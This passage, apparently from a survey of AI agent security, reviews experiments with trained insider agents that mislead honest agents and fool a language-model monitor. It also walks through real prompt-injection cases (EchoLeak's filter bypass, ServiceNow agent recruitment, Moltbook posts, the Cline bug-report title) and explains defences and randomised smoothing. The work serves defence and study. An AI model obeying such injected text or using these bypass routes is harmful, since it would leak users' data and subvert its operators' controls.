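Both kinds of insider clearly did harm, but the results don't establish that training made the insider more effective. The two differed by three percentage points over 500 games each, which could easily be chance. The trained insider did better than the prompted one in five of the ten combinations and worse in the other five. With two stubborn agents and one neutral one, groups reached agreement more often when the trained insider was present (96%) than when there was no insider (82%), so 50 games per combination are probably too few to say much about any one combination.

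Six months later, several of the same researchers reported a stronger attack in *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They trained an insider that wrote its own messages as well as choosing numbers. They trained it against a language model that imitated the honest agents, which ran on Qwen3.5-9B. With this insider, the share of games ending in agreement fell from 45.8% to 14.0%. An insider that named random numbers lowered the share to 30.4%, about half as large a drop.

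The honest agents failed to agree in more than half of the games even without an insider, which makes this result hard to compare with the earlier one. They ran on a small model and had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and either could explain the low starting rate. Tests on other models are more informative because most of those groups rarely failed without an insider. Without any retraining, the insider reduced agreement from 95.5% to 20.7% on Qwen2.5-32B and from 92.1% to 28.8% on Mistral Small. On Gemma 3 12B, agreement fell only from 94.1% to 75.3%.

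Longer games didn't solve the problem. In groups of four to eight honest agents, about two thirds of the games with an insider still had no agreement after 50 rounds, compared with 35% to 48% of those without one. The insider's place in the network mattered more. When every message had to pass through the insider at the centre of a star, agreement fell from 24.1% to 1.8%, but an insider that could reach only one honest agent did no measurable harm.

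### Persuasion in debate

An insider can also use arguments to mislead the other agents in a debate. Ju and colleagues gave three honest agents and one insider 400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The insider argued for a particular wrong option throughout. Each agent answered alone, then read the others' answers and short arguments before answering again. After three rounds, the honest agents submitted final answers and the majority decided.

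The honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4%. In one debate about what a Python program returns for the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4, an honest agent correctly answered 10 but switched to 12 after the insider gave 12 as the sum. The final count excluded the insider's vote, so the insider could overturn the majority only by persuading honest agents to change their answers.

The strongest earlier attack that Ju and colleagues reproduced left accuracy at 42.8%. Its developers had trained it to persuade a single listener, using a different set of questions. On 50 questions like those, it was about as effective as the new insider. The insider still worked well on other subjects, reducing accuracy on medical exam questions from 84.0% to 33.7%.

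Ju and colleagues also had a language model read each finished debate and identify which agent, if any, was working against the group. It identified the insider in only 13.0% of debates, but flagged an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no insider. The monitor ran on the same model as the honest agents, so an argument that fooled them was likely to fool it too. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) raises the same objection to using a language model as a judge that can overturn a group's vote, since the judge tends to share the debaters' blind spots.

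### Filters and training against an insider

Ju and colleagues tested three filters that hide some messages from the honest agents, and one form of extra training:

- W-MSR ignores outliers. In the number task, each agent ignores the highest and lowest numbers it receives. In the debate, it ignores the dissenting answer with the least support.
- CP-WBFT ignores agents that are less confident than the reader. The software calculates confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its output, so an agent can't simply claim to be certain.
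- SAC has a language model rate each message for reliability. An agent ignores the lowest-rated message if it scores below the agent's own.
- Adversarial training fine-tunes the honest agents on debates with an insider, so that they prefer the answers they gave to the same questions without one.

| Defence | Agreement, no insider | Agreement, insider | Debate accuracy, no insider | Debate accuracy, insider |
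|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 14.0% | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| W-MSR | not measured | 23.3% | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| CP-WBFT | 71.5% | 13.8% | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| SAC | 25.1% | 13.7% | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial training | not tested | not tested | 71.3% | 68.8% |

W-MSR was the best filter, but it relies on the outlier being the liar. If most agents are wrong, it hides the one that is right. CP-WBFT helped honest groups agree but made no difference once the trained insider was present. SAC made agreement harder even without an insider. The version used in the number task hid the insider's message but left its number visible, so the result may understate what SAC can do.

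W-MSR and CP-WBFT come from research on networks with faulty or malicious members, a field with its own mathematical guarantees. Ju and colleagues don't assume that these guarantees apply to language-model agents. W-MSR, for example, controls which numbers an agent receives, but a language model can still output any number.

Adversarial training almost eliminated the insider's effect. It also raised accuracy against the strongest earlier attack from 42.8% to 68.1%, although the training data contained no examples of that attack. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain the insider against any of the defences, so 68.8% is probably too optimistic for an attacker who can adapt to the hardened agents. None of the four defences uses randomised smoothing, so the results are not evidence for or against the smoothing defence that other researchers have proposed for the number task.

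### When a majority vote protects

A vote protects a group if most voters are honest, the honest ones are usually right, and their mistakes are independent. Suppose five agents choose between two answers. Each honest agent is right with probability p, and b corrupted agents always vote for the wrong answer. The group needs three correct votes, so the probability that it decides correctly is

P = Σ C(5 − b, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵇ⁻ᵏ, for k from 3 to 5 − b

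where C(5 − b, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of the 5 − b honest ones.

| Accuracy of each honest agent | No corrupted agents | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 85.7% | 0% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 81.9% | 51.2% | 0% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 65.2% | 34.3% | 0% |

An honest majority is therefore not enough when the questions are hard. With two corrupted agents, all three honest ones have to be right. If each honest agent is right 70% of the time, the group does far worse than one honest agent would alone.

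Correlated errors remove much of the benefit of voting even when no agent is corrupted. If all the agents make exactly the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than one agent. The debates without an insider came close to this. Three independent agents with 68.9% accuracy would reach a correct majority about 77% of the time, but these agents did so only 69.1% of the time. They ran on the same model and had discussed each question for three rounds, so their final answers were far from independent.

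Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, measured how the accuracy of a vote changes as the number of corrupted agents grows. They gave some of five agents a private message favouring a particular wrong answer, then took a vote without discussion. The table gives the vote's accuracy for four of their 30 combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | One corrupted | Two | Three | Four |
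|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, tracking swapped objects | 98.4% | 93.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, school mathematics | 97.5% | 96.0% | 19.4% | 8.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1, school mathematics | 99.0% | 97.0% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, school mathematics | 98.4% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 85.2% |

In these experiments, a "corrupted" agent is one that received the message, whether or not it obeyed. Llama's accuracy collapsed at three corrupted agents, as the formula predicts. Qwen3's accuracy held up because its agents often ignored the message. When all five received it, they were still right 75.0% of the time.

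Liu and colleagues prove that no voting rule can overcome a corrupted majority if it uses only the final answers and treats all agents and all answers alike. Suppose three agents vote for A and two for B. If A is correct and the two agents voting for B are corrupted, a rule that usually withstands two corrupted agents must choose A more than half of the time. If B is correct and the three agents voting for A are corrupted, the votes are the same, so the rule wrongly chooses A more than half of the time. To do better, a group has to trust some agents more than others or consider the reasons behind the votes.

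### Weighing agents and reasons

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights agents by their past performance. Relying on reputation alone is risky, because an attacker's agents can behave well until they are trusted. In one example, three malicious agents with high reputations could outvote seven honest ones. The system therefore also checks each current answer for quality and signs of manipulation. It limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, because their answers are not independent.

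The tests covered attackers that agree on one wrong answer, attackers that support it with different arguments, and attackers that first build a reputation. On competition mathematics, MiniRep averaged 62.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. The cap on each model's weight works only if the system knows which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues assume a registry provides this information, so an attacker who can register copies under false names could get around the cap.

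Discussion before a vote can help honest agents correct a corrupted majority, but it can also let a corrupted minority mislead honest agents who would otherwise have won. Liu and colleagues had the five agents read one another's answers and revise their own before voting. Compared with a vote without discussion, accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points when three or four agents were corrupted, and fell by 5.2 points when one or two were.

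Liu and colleagues obtained better results by having the agents write an answer together. Each agent adds at most 100 tokens to a shared text and passes it on, so an honest agent can correct a mistake before the answer is complete. The group writes five such texts and votes on the results. This raised accuracy over an ordinary vote by an average of 25.1 percentage points when a majority of agents were corrupted and 0.1 points when a minority were. The 0.1-point average includes some large losses. With two corrupted agents, Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy on algebra problems fell from 81.2% to 64.1%.

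To see why the method worked, Liu and colleagues measured how each turn changed the odds of the correct answer against the planted one. They used 32 algebra problems, with three corrupted agents and two honest ones. On average, an honest turn raised the logarithm of the odds by 0.352, while a corrupted turn lowered it by only 0.047. A full cycle therefore raised the logarithm by about 0.56 (2 × 0.352 − 3 × 0.047), which multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

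The corrupted agents in this test had a fixed message and no training in persuasion. If each honest turn still raised the logarithm by 0.352, each corrupted turn would have to lower it by more than 0.235, five times the measured effect, to turn the cycle against the correct answer. Ju and colleagues' insider might achieve this, since training and careful choice of messages made it far more persuasive than an insider that was only prompted, but nobody has reported testing it against shared writing.

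## What has been observed in deployed agent systems

Researchers have shown many ways to inject text into agent products in everyday use, but they have documented far fewer real attacks. The table lists five of the better-documented cases from 2025 and 2026. Three are demonstrations in which researchers exploited the weakness, and two are attacks by unknown outsiders. The ServiceNow case is the only one in which injected text clearly led one agent to bring in another.

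| Product | Type | What entered | Boundary crossed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant | Demonstration | An email | From a stranger's message to company data, and out again | None known |
| Now Assist, ServiceNow's agents for business software | Demonstration | A support ticket | From a minor user to an administrator's powers | None known |
| Moltbook, a social network for agents | Demonstration | Posts with a link | From a public post to the actions of other people's agents | None, as the link was harmless |
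| Moltbook | Attack | Posts with instructions to move cryptocurrency | The same, if any agent obeyed | None confirmed |
| Cline, a coding assistant | Attack | Probably the title of a bug report | From a public bug report to the release process | Unwanted software on users' computers |

### An email and a support ticket

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a company's emails and documents to answer an employee's questions, so a stranger's email can enter the same context as confidential files. Aim Labs, a security research group, found that a single email could make Copilot leak company data without the employee clicking on anything. Ravia (2025) reported in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the group had disclosed several versions of the attack to Microsoft.

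Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, traced how the attack got past Microsoft's defences. The email first evaded a classifier that looks for injected instructions. Copilot then put confidential data into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software normally removed such links but missed this one because it used a less common notation. The link pointed to an image, so the software loaded it automatically. Another defence blocked images from unknown domains, so the attack used an approved Microsoft Teams address, and a Microsoft service forwarded the data to the attacker's server.

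Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. These scores reflect how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, not how often anyone has tried it. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. In GCVE, a public vulnerability database, Microsoft lists the flaw as affecting a service that it hosts itself. This meant customers had nothing to install, but it also leaves outsiders with few ways to check whether anyone used the attack.

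EchoLeak involved only one agent. In ServiceNow's Now Assist, an agent that cannot finish a task can get help from other agents, which an orchestrator finds. AppOmni, a company that sells security software for such products, tested this with two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that sorts support tickets and one that reads and edits records. A user with few privileges filed a ticket containing instructions to add the text of another ticket, which the user was not allowed to read, to the one they had filed. When an administrator started the sorting agent on the ticket, it recruited the record agent, which copied the text. The user could then read it in their own ticket.

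This is another example of the confused deputy problem. An administrator had started the task, so the agents had that administrator's privileges, although the instructions came from someone else. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and to send confidential data out by email.

Agents that a company publishes to the same channel can find one another by default, and AppOmni says administrators often don't realise this. Requiring a person to approve each use of a powerful tool would give the administrator a chance to stop the attack. Putting the sorting agent in a separate team would keep it from reaching the record agent. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation.

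### Moltbook

Moltbook, which launched in January 2026, is a discussion site where AI agents post and reply to one another. Many of them run on OpenClaw, the assistant used in the AgentWorm experiments. By default they check the site every 30 minutes, so they regularly read text from strangers. Some can run commands or make payments.

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an attempted theft. One account attracted readers with a post that claimed to give away its owner's cryptocurrency key. Its other posts contained instructions for agents to create a payment tool that needed no confirmation and to transfer funds with it. Some agents warned others in the comments. Zenity Labs did not verify whether any agent had paid.

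The same group, Zenity Labs, then ran its own campaign, described in *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. In preliminary tests, agents running on GPT-5.2 and Claude models largely ignored posts that looked like simple injections but responded well to stories about how agents work. The group published many such stories, each with a harmless link, from several accounts and used the same accounts to upvote them. In less than a week, the linked page received over 1,600 requests from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries.

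Zenity Labs counts each address as one agent that it manipulated, but several agents can share an address, and one agent can use several. The write-up also gives two different totals, over 1,000 agents in the results and "hundreds" in the conclusion. Following a link is weak evidence of manipulation, because an agent whose owner has asked it to browse the site might follow the link anyway.

Some agents republished variations of the posts. Of the five cases, this is the closest to the self-replication of Prompt Infection in the laboratory, but Zenity Labs gives only three examples and no total count. It is also unclear whether the copies led more agents to the link.

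The site's design made spreading difficult. A new post stayed in the feed for about five to ten minutes, so an agent that checked every 30 minutes had at most a one-in-three chance of seeing it there. Conversations were also short. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post and that no thread went deeper than four replies.

Estimates of how common attacks are on Moltbook depend heavily on how an attack is defined. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by 10a Labs, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts and labelled 18.28% of them harmful. Most of these were manipulative or abusive. Only 1.48% of all posts were labelled malicious, a category that includes scams, attempts to steal passwords and instructions to run commands on the owner's computer. A security specialist checked the posts in this category by hand.

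Zhang and colleagues instead searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments for patterns typical of attacks. They found 15,915 attacks and classed 3.7% of them as prompt injection, which is about 590 injections, or 0.12% of all posts and comments. The true number could be much higher, since they also found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, including stock injection phrases, in another scan. The category also includes things that are not prompt injection in the usual sense, such as a post with code for cheating the site's voting system.

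An agent that reads 15 new posts every 30 minutes reads 720 a day. If attacks were evenly spread, about 11 of those posts would be malicious by 10a Labs' count, and fewer than one would be an injection by Zhang and colleagues' count. In practice, attacks are far from evenly spread. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* reports that researchers traced most of the injection activity they observed to a single actor, so the rate could change sharply if one actor started or stopped.

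Zhang and colleagues also classed 7.5% of agents' responses to attacks as defensive and 4.9% as compliant, while 17.0% discussed the attack as a philosophical idea. A compliant reply doesn't prove that the agent did what it agreed to do, and an agent could also obey without replying.

### The unauthorised release of Cline

The attack with the clearest consequences hit Cline, an open-source coding assistant with about five million installations. In December 2025, its maintainers added an agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, the site that hosts Cline's code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. The title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands. The security researcher adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, worked out how an attacker could get from a bug report to Cline's users:

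1. The attacker files a report whose title contains false instructions, and the agent installs the attacker's program.
2. The program floods the project's cache, a shared store of files that speeds up later jobs. GitHub deletes the genuine files to make room, and the program replaces them with altered ones.
3. The job that publishes a test version every night loads the altered files, which steal its publishing credentials.
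4. The attacker uses these credentials, which also work for the main version, to publish a malicious update.

The researcher tried the first step in a copy of the project and reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until the researcher published the details on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent and replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* describes OpenClaw as unrelated and non-malicious, and the release contained no other changes. Cline marked the version as obsolete about eight hours after it appeared.

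Nobody has proved that the attacker got in through the agent. Several nightly jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggested a cache attack. adnanthekhan calls the bug-report agent the most obvious way in but says the actual route is unclear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited prompt injection. If the agent was the way in, the attack went from one agent to ordinary build software without needing a second agent.

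TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes another attack on coding agents, based on one company's account. Forever Security says it found a file of agent instructions in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file had a name that leads coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code to treat its contents as guidance from the user. Its instructions were to install malware and send out session tokens, which would give an attacker access to the user's accounts. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage. It could not determine how the file got there, but suspects that a compromised website placed it through the browser.

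### Developers' published rates

Cline's bug-report agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest attack success rate in the public contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, yet it obeyed the injected title in every one of adnanthekhan's tests. The title's position in the prompt itself, beside the maintainers' instructions, helped the attack, whereas the contest tested text in outside content. Installing a package also looks like a normal step for an agent that works on code. A low attack success rate in testing is therefore little protection if the surrounding software puts strangers' text among the model's instructions.

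The attack success rates that developers report for 2026 models also depend on test conditions. For example, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface without safeguards, the rate rose more than fourfold between the first attempt and the 200th. The results that Schneier quotes for newer models come from tests that allowed 15 attempts. By 10a Labs' count, an agent on Moltbook could come across 15 malicious posts in under a day and a half, although most would be cruder than the attacks in these tests.

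A customer's risk also depends on how often attackers target the product and on what the agent is allowed to do.

### Unreported incidents and missing denominators

Some attacks would leave victims almost no trace to find. In a demonstration called ShadowLeak, researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web. The agent searched the inbox for private data and sent it to the attacker as part of a web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the service's side, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might not record it. The attack succeeded in all of the researchers' repeated tests.

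Counts of registered vulnerabilities also miss cases where the product worked as designed. ServiceNow regards its agents' behaviour as intended, and Forever Security says there is nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch. Companies' assurances can be wrong. Cline stated on 11 February that it had revoked all its old publishing tokens, but someone used one of them six days later. AppOmni and Forever Security, however, have a reason to emphasise the danger, because they sell protection against the attacks they describe.

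Attempted attacks on deployed agents are easier to count than successful ones. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency, but finding such pages doesn't show how many agents paid. Laboratory results can't fill this gap because evaluations of agents differ in their tasks, assumed attackers and reporting, as Syed and colleagues point out.

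Even on Moltbook, where the posts are public, nobody knows how many independent agents there are. The site claimed 1.5 million, but Fortune (2026) reported that the security company Wiz had found about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents each. The 1,000 addresses in Zenity Labs' campaign would represent 0.07% of the claimed agents if each belonged to a different agent, or about 6% of the owners if each belonged to a different person. Neither percentage is the success rate of the campaign's posts, which depends on how many agents read them.

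## The theorem behind randomised smoothing

The certificates of randomised smoothing rest on a theorem about random noise. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, derived an early version from methods that limit how much one record in a database can affect a published result, treating the pixels of an image as the records. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the strongest guarantee that normally distributed noise allows. (This is a different Cohen from the one who tested the email worm.)

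The theorem applies to inputs made of numbers, such as the brightness values in an image. Nobody can add a small random amount to a word, so smoothing methods for text randomly mask or delete words instead.

### The smoothed classifier

Let f be the base model, a classifier that gives one of several answers to each input x. The input is a list of d numbers, scaled here so that 0 is dark and 1 is full brightness. To smooth f, the procedure adds a separate random amount to each number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If ε is the list of random amounts, the smoothed model g is

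g(x) = the answer c for which P( f(x + ε) = c ) is largest

An attacker adds a list of changes δ to the input. The size of the attack, ‖δ‖, is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attack of size 1 can take one value from dark to full brightness, or change 1,000 values by about 8 of the 255 brightness levels each.

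Suppose the most common answer, A, has a probability of at least p_A under the noise, and every other answer has a probability of at most p_B. The theorem states that g(x + δ) = A for every attack with ‖δ‖ < R, where

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into z. For example, Φ⁻¹(50%) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(90%) is 1.28. If A gets 90% of the vote and another answer gets the remaining 10%, the certified radius R is 1.28σ. If the split is 99% to 1%, R is 2.33σ.

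The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size and can give random answers. Most other certification methods rely on details of how the network is built, and they become too slow or too imprecise on large networks.

### The proof

The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and those of the attacked input form an identical cloud centred on x + δ. Given the vote shares in the clean cloud, the proof must show that A still leads in the attacked cloud, whatever f is.

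It does this by finding the worst case: among all classifiers that answer A on a share p_A of the clean cloud, the one that answers A least often on the attacked cloud. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes this classifier intuitively as answering A for copies that are likely in the clean cloud but unlikely in the attacked one.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, makes this exact. It uses the ratio of each possible copy z's probability density in the attacked cloud to its density in the clean cloud. Let S be the set of copies for which this ratio is at most t, with t chosen so that S contains exactly a share p_A of the clean cloud. The lemma compares a classifier that answers A on S and nowhere else with any classifier that answers A at least as often on the clean cloud.

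The other classifier may lose some copies inside S, by not answering A on them, and gain some outside S, by answering A on them. In the clean cloud, its gains are at least as large as its losses. Moving to the attacked cloud multiplies the losses by at most t and the gains by more than t, so the gains are still at least as large. The other classifier therefore answers A on the attacked cloud at least as often as the classifier based on S does, so the classifier based on S is the worst case.

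For normal noise, the density ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of the attack. S is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the problem has only one dimension left. Along that line the noise has standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, which gives

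share of A after the attack ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The same argument with the inequalities reversed limits any other answer B:

share of B after the attack ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ )

A is certain to win if its lower limit is above B's upper limit. Because Φ is strictly increasing, this is the same as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the radius R.

For example, if σ = 0.5 and the vote shares are 90% and 10%, A keeps at least 61% of the vote under an attack of size 0.5. At the certified radius of 0.64, the guaranteed share falls to 50%.

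R is the largest radius that anyone can prove from the vote shares alone. For any attack larger than R, there is a base model with exactly these vote shares, built from flat boundaries like that of S, whose smoothed answer changes. A particular base model may be far more robust than its certificate guarantees, so a small radius is not evidence that a successful attack exists. Cohen and colleagues construct a base model whose smoothed answer is the same for every input, although its certified radius at one point is arbitrarily small.

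### Estimating the vote

The exact vote shares of a neural network are impossible to compute, so the procedure estimates them from a sample:

1. It runs the base model on a small number of noisy copies, 100 in the experiments, and picks the most common answer.
2. It runs the model on a larger number of new copies, usually 100,000, and counts how many give that answer.
3. From the count it calculates a lower confidence bound for p_A, which is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
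4. It sets p_B to 1 − p_A, the most that any other answer could have, and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the bound for p_A is not above 50%, the procedure abstains, meaning that it gives no certificate.

The second step needs new copies because the leading answer in a sample is often ahead partly by chance, and counting the same copies again would overstate its share.

The confidence bound makes the certified radius much smaller when there are few samples. If 90 of 100 copies agree, the bound is about 77.5%, and the certified radius is 0.76σ instead of the 1.28σ that a true share of 90% would give.

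The 0.1% error rate applies to each certificate, so up to one in every 1,000 could be wrong on average. Lowering the error rate to one in a million reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.46σ to 2.21σ when 1,000 copies all agree.

A system that needs only the smoothed model's answer, without a radius, can use fewer copies. It takes the vote and abstains if the lead could plausibly be due to chance. At the same error rate, if 100 copies split between two answers, the system abstains unless the winner has at least 67 votes. Cohen and colleagues tested this procedure on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with σ = 0.25. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The share of correct answers rose only from 65% to 69%, because the smoothed model was wrong on most of the images where the procedure had abstained.

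An attacker can force the procedure to abstain without leaving the certified radius, because the theorem guarantees the winning answer but not the size of its lead. If A starts with 90% of the vote, an attack of size 1.23σ is within the radius but may cut A's share to 52%. A vote of 100 copies would then almost always end in abstention. An attacker could use this to stop an agent from working. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winner keeps a minimum lead.

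### The ceiling set by the number of copies

Even if all n copies agree, the true share of A may be below 100%. If it were p, the probability of n identical answers would be pⁿ. The lower bound at an error rate of 0.001 is the value of p for which this probability equals 0.001, which is 0.001^(1/n). With p_B = 1 − p_A, the largest radius that n copies can certify is therefore

R = σ Φ⁻¹( 0.001^(1/n) )

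| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound for p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81σ |

Nine copies are too few to certify anything, because the bound is only 46%. Beyond 100 copies, each tenfold increase adds less than 1σ to the radius.

The developer can raise the ceiling by increasing σ, but the base model then has to classify noisier inputs. The next table gives results for 500 ImageNet images, with 100,000 copies per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with at least the stated radius.

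| σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified, radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the ceiling, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5. One summary in the paper lists the 19% at radius 2 under σ = 0.5, which must be a mistake, because 100,000 copies are not enough to certify that radius at that noise level.

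Cohen and colleagues had to train the base model on noisy images to get even these accuracies. A developer who can't retrain the model can first pass each noisy copy through a denoiser, a separate model that removes most of the noise. The theorem still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) describes a combination of two ready-made models that achieved strong results on ImageNet this way.

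The number of copies matters much more when each one requires a call to a language model. The image classifier took 110 seconds to process 100,000 copies, or about a thousandth of a second each. If a language model takes one second per call, 1,000 calls take 17 minutes and 100,000 take 28 hours when run one after another. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. An agent that reads 50 web pages would need 50,000 calls to check each page with 1,000 copies. Ten copies per page would need only 500 calls, but the resulting radius of 0.003σ is practically worthless. Delattre and Cao say that 10,000 to 100,000 samples per input are still usually required.

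### Stable answers and correct answers

A certificate covers inputs within R of the input the system received. Suppose an attacker changes a clean input by a distance of 4, and the system certifies the altered version with a radius of 1.5. The certificate is valid, but the clean input lies outside that radius and may have a different answer. The system never received the clean input, so it can't measure how far the attacker moved it. The certificate shows that the attack left the answer unchanged only if we assume that the attacker moved the input by less than 1.5.

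A large radius doesn't support that assumption, because an attacker who can change the input freely can choose an input for which almost every noisy copy gives the wrong answer, and the radius will then be large too. The assumption is especially hard to justify for language models because, as Delattre and Cao point out, there is no clear notion of a small change to a prompt.

Researchers avoid this problem in their tests by certifying clean examples. Certified accuracy at radius 1 is then a lower bound, apart from sampling error, on the smoothed model's accuracy against any attack smaller than 1. For a deployed system, Lecuyer and colleagues suggest acting only on predictions that pass the robustness check. The check is useful if the system's designers have a separate reason to believe that attackers can make only small changes.

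A stable answer can be wrong, as with the summariser that misreads the original page. A classifier that calls every web page safe gets 100% of the vote for "safe", and its true radius is unlimited. In the ImageNet tests with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, the procedure returned the smoothed model's answer for 99% of the images, and that answer was correct for 69% of all images and wrong for 30%. A wrong answer still receives a certificate if it wins clearly more than half of the vote.

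### When the output is a number

Agents that have to agree on a number can't simply vote, since every copy may produce a slightly different one. Averaging the outputs seems the natural alternative, but the guarantee for an average depends on the lowest and highest numbers that the base model could ever return. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, give the bound. If the outputs always lie between l and u and their average under the noise is m, the average after an attack lies between

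l + (u − l) Φ( Φ⁻¹((m − l)/(u − l)) − ‖δ‖/σ ) and l + (u − l) Φ( Φ⁻¹((m − l)/(u − l)) + ‖δ‖/σ )

For example, suppose the permitted numbers run from 0 to 100 and every noisy copy returns something between 49 and 51, with an average of 50. For an attack of size σ/2, the bound guarantees only that the new average lies between 30.9 and 69.1. The bound is this wide because it uses only the average and the permitted range, and a model that returned 0 half of the time and 100 the other half would have the same average. If the outputs have no limits, there is no guarantee, because an output that is very rare before the attack could be arbitrarily large and become more common after it. The earlier guarantee by Lecuyer and colleagues also requires a known maximum for this reason. A vote share meets this requirement because it is an average that always lies between 0 and 1.

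Median smoothing avoids the problem by returning the middle output instead of the average. For any threshold, whether an output falls below it is a yes-or-no question, so the bound from the proof applies to the share of outputs below the threshold. It follows that the median after an attack of size at most ‖δ‖ lies between two percentiles of the clean outputs:

lower percentile = Φ( −‖δ‖/σ ), upper percentile = Φ( ‖δ‖/σ )

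For an attack of size σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. In the example, both lie between 49 and 51, so the median stays in that range. For an attack of size 2σ, they are the 2nd and 98th percentiles, so the guarantee depends on how spread out the more extreme outputs are. In practice, the procedure sorts a sample of outputs and picks positions slightly further from the middle to allow for sampling error. The certificate is an interval of possible answers, whereas a certificate for a vote guarantees one answer.

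Chiang and colleagues used median smoothing for software that draws boxes around objects in photographs, and certified each coordinate of a box separately. A median also has the advantage of being a number the model returned. If most copies give one of two different boxes, the average box may contain no object.

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) extended the idea to outputs such as images, sets or pieces of text. The method needs only a measure of distance between two outputs. It finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs and returns its centre. An attacker then has to move most of the outputs a long way to move the centre far.

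The guarantee uses a radius r large enough that a ball of radius r around the clean centre contains more than half of the outputs after any permitted attack. The smallest ball for the attacked input contains at least half of the same outputs, and its radius is at most r. These two shares add up to more than 100%, so the balls must have at least one output in common. That output is within r of both centres, so the centres are at most 2r apart.

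The bound from the proof also gives r. For the ball to contain half of the outputs after an attack of size σ, it must contain 84% of them before the attack. Finding the smallest such ball exactly can take too long, so Kumar and Goldstein centre the ball on the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This weakens the guarantee from 2r to 3r. Their procedure, like the voting procedure, abstains if the sample is too uncertain.

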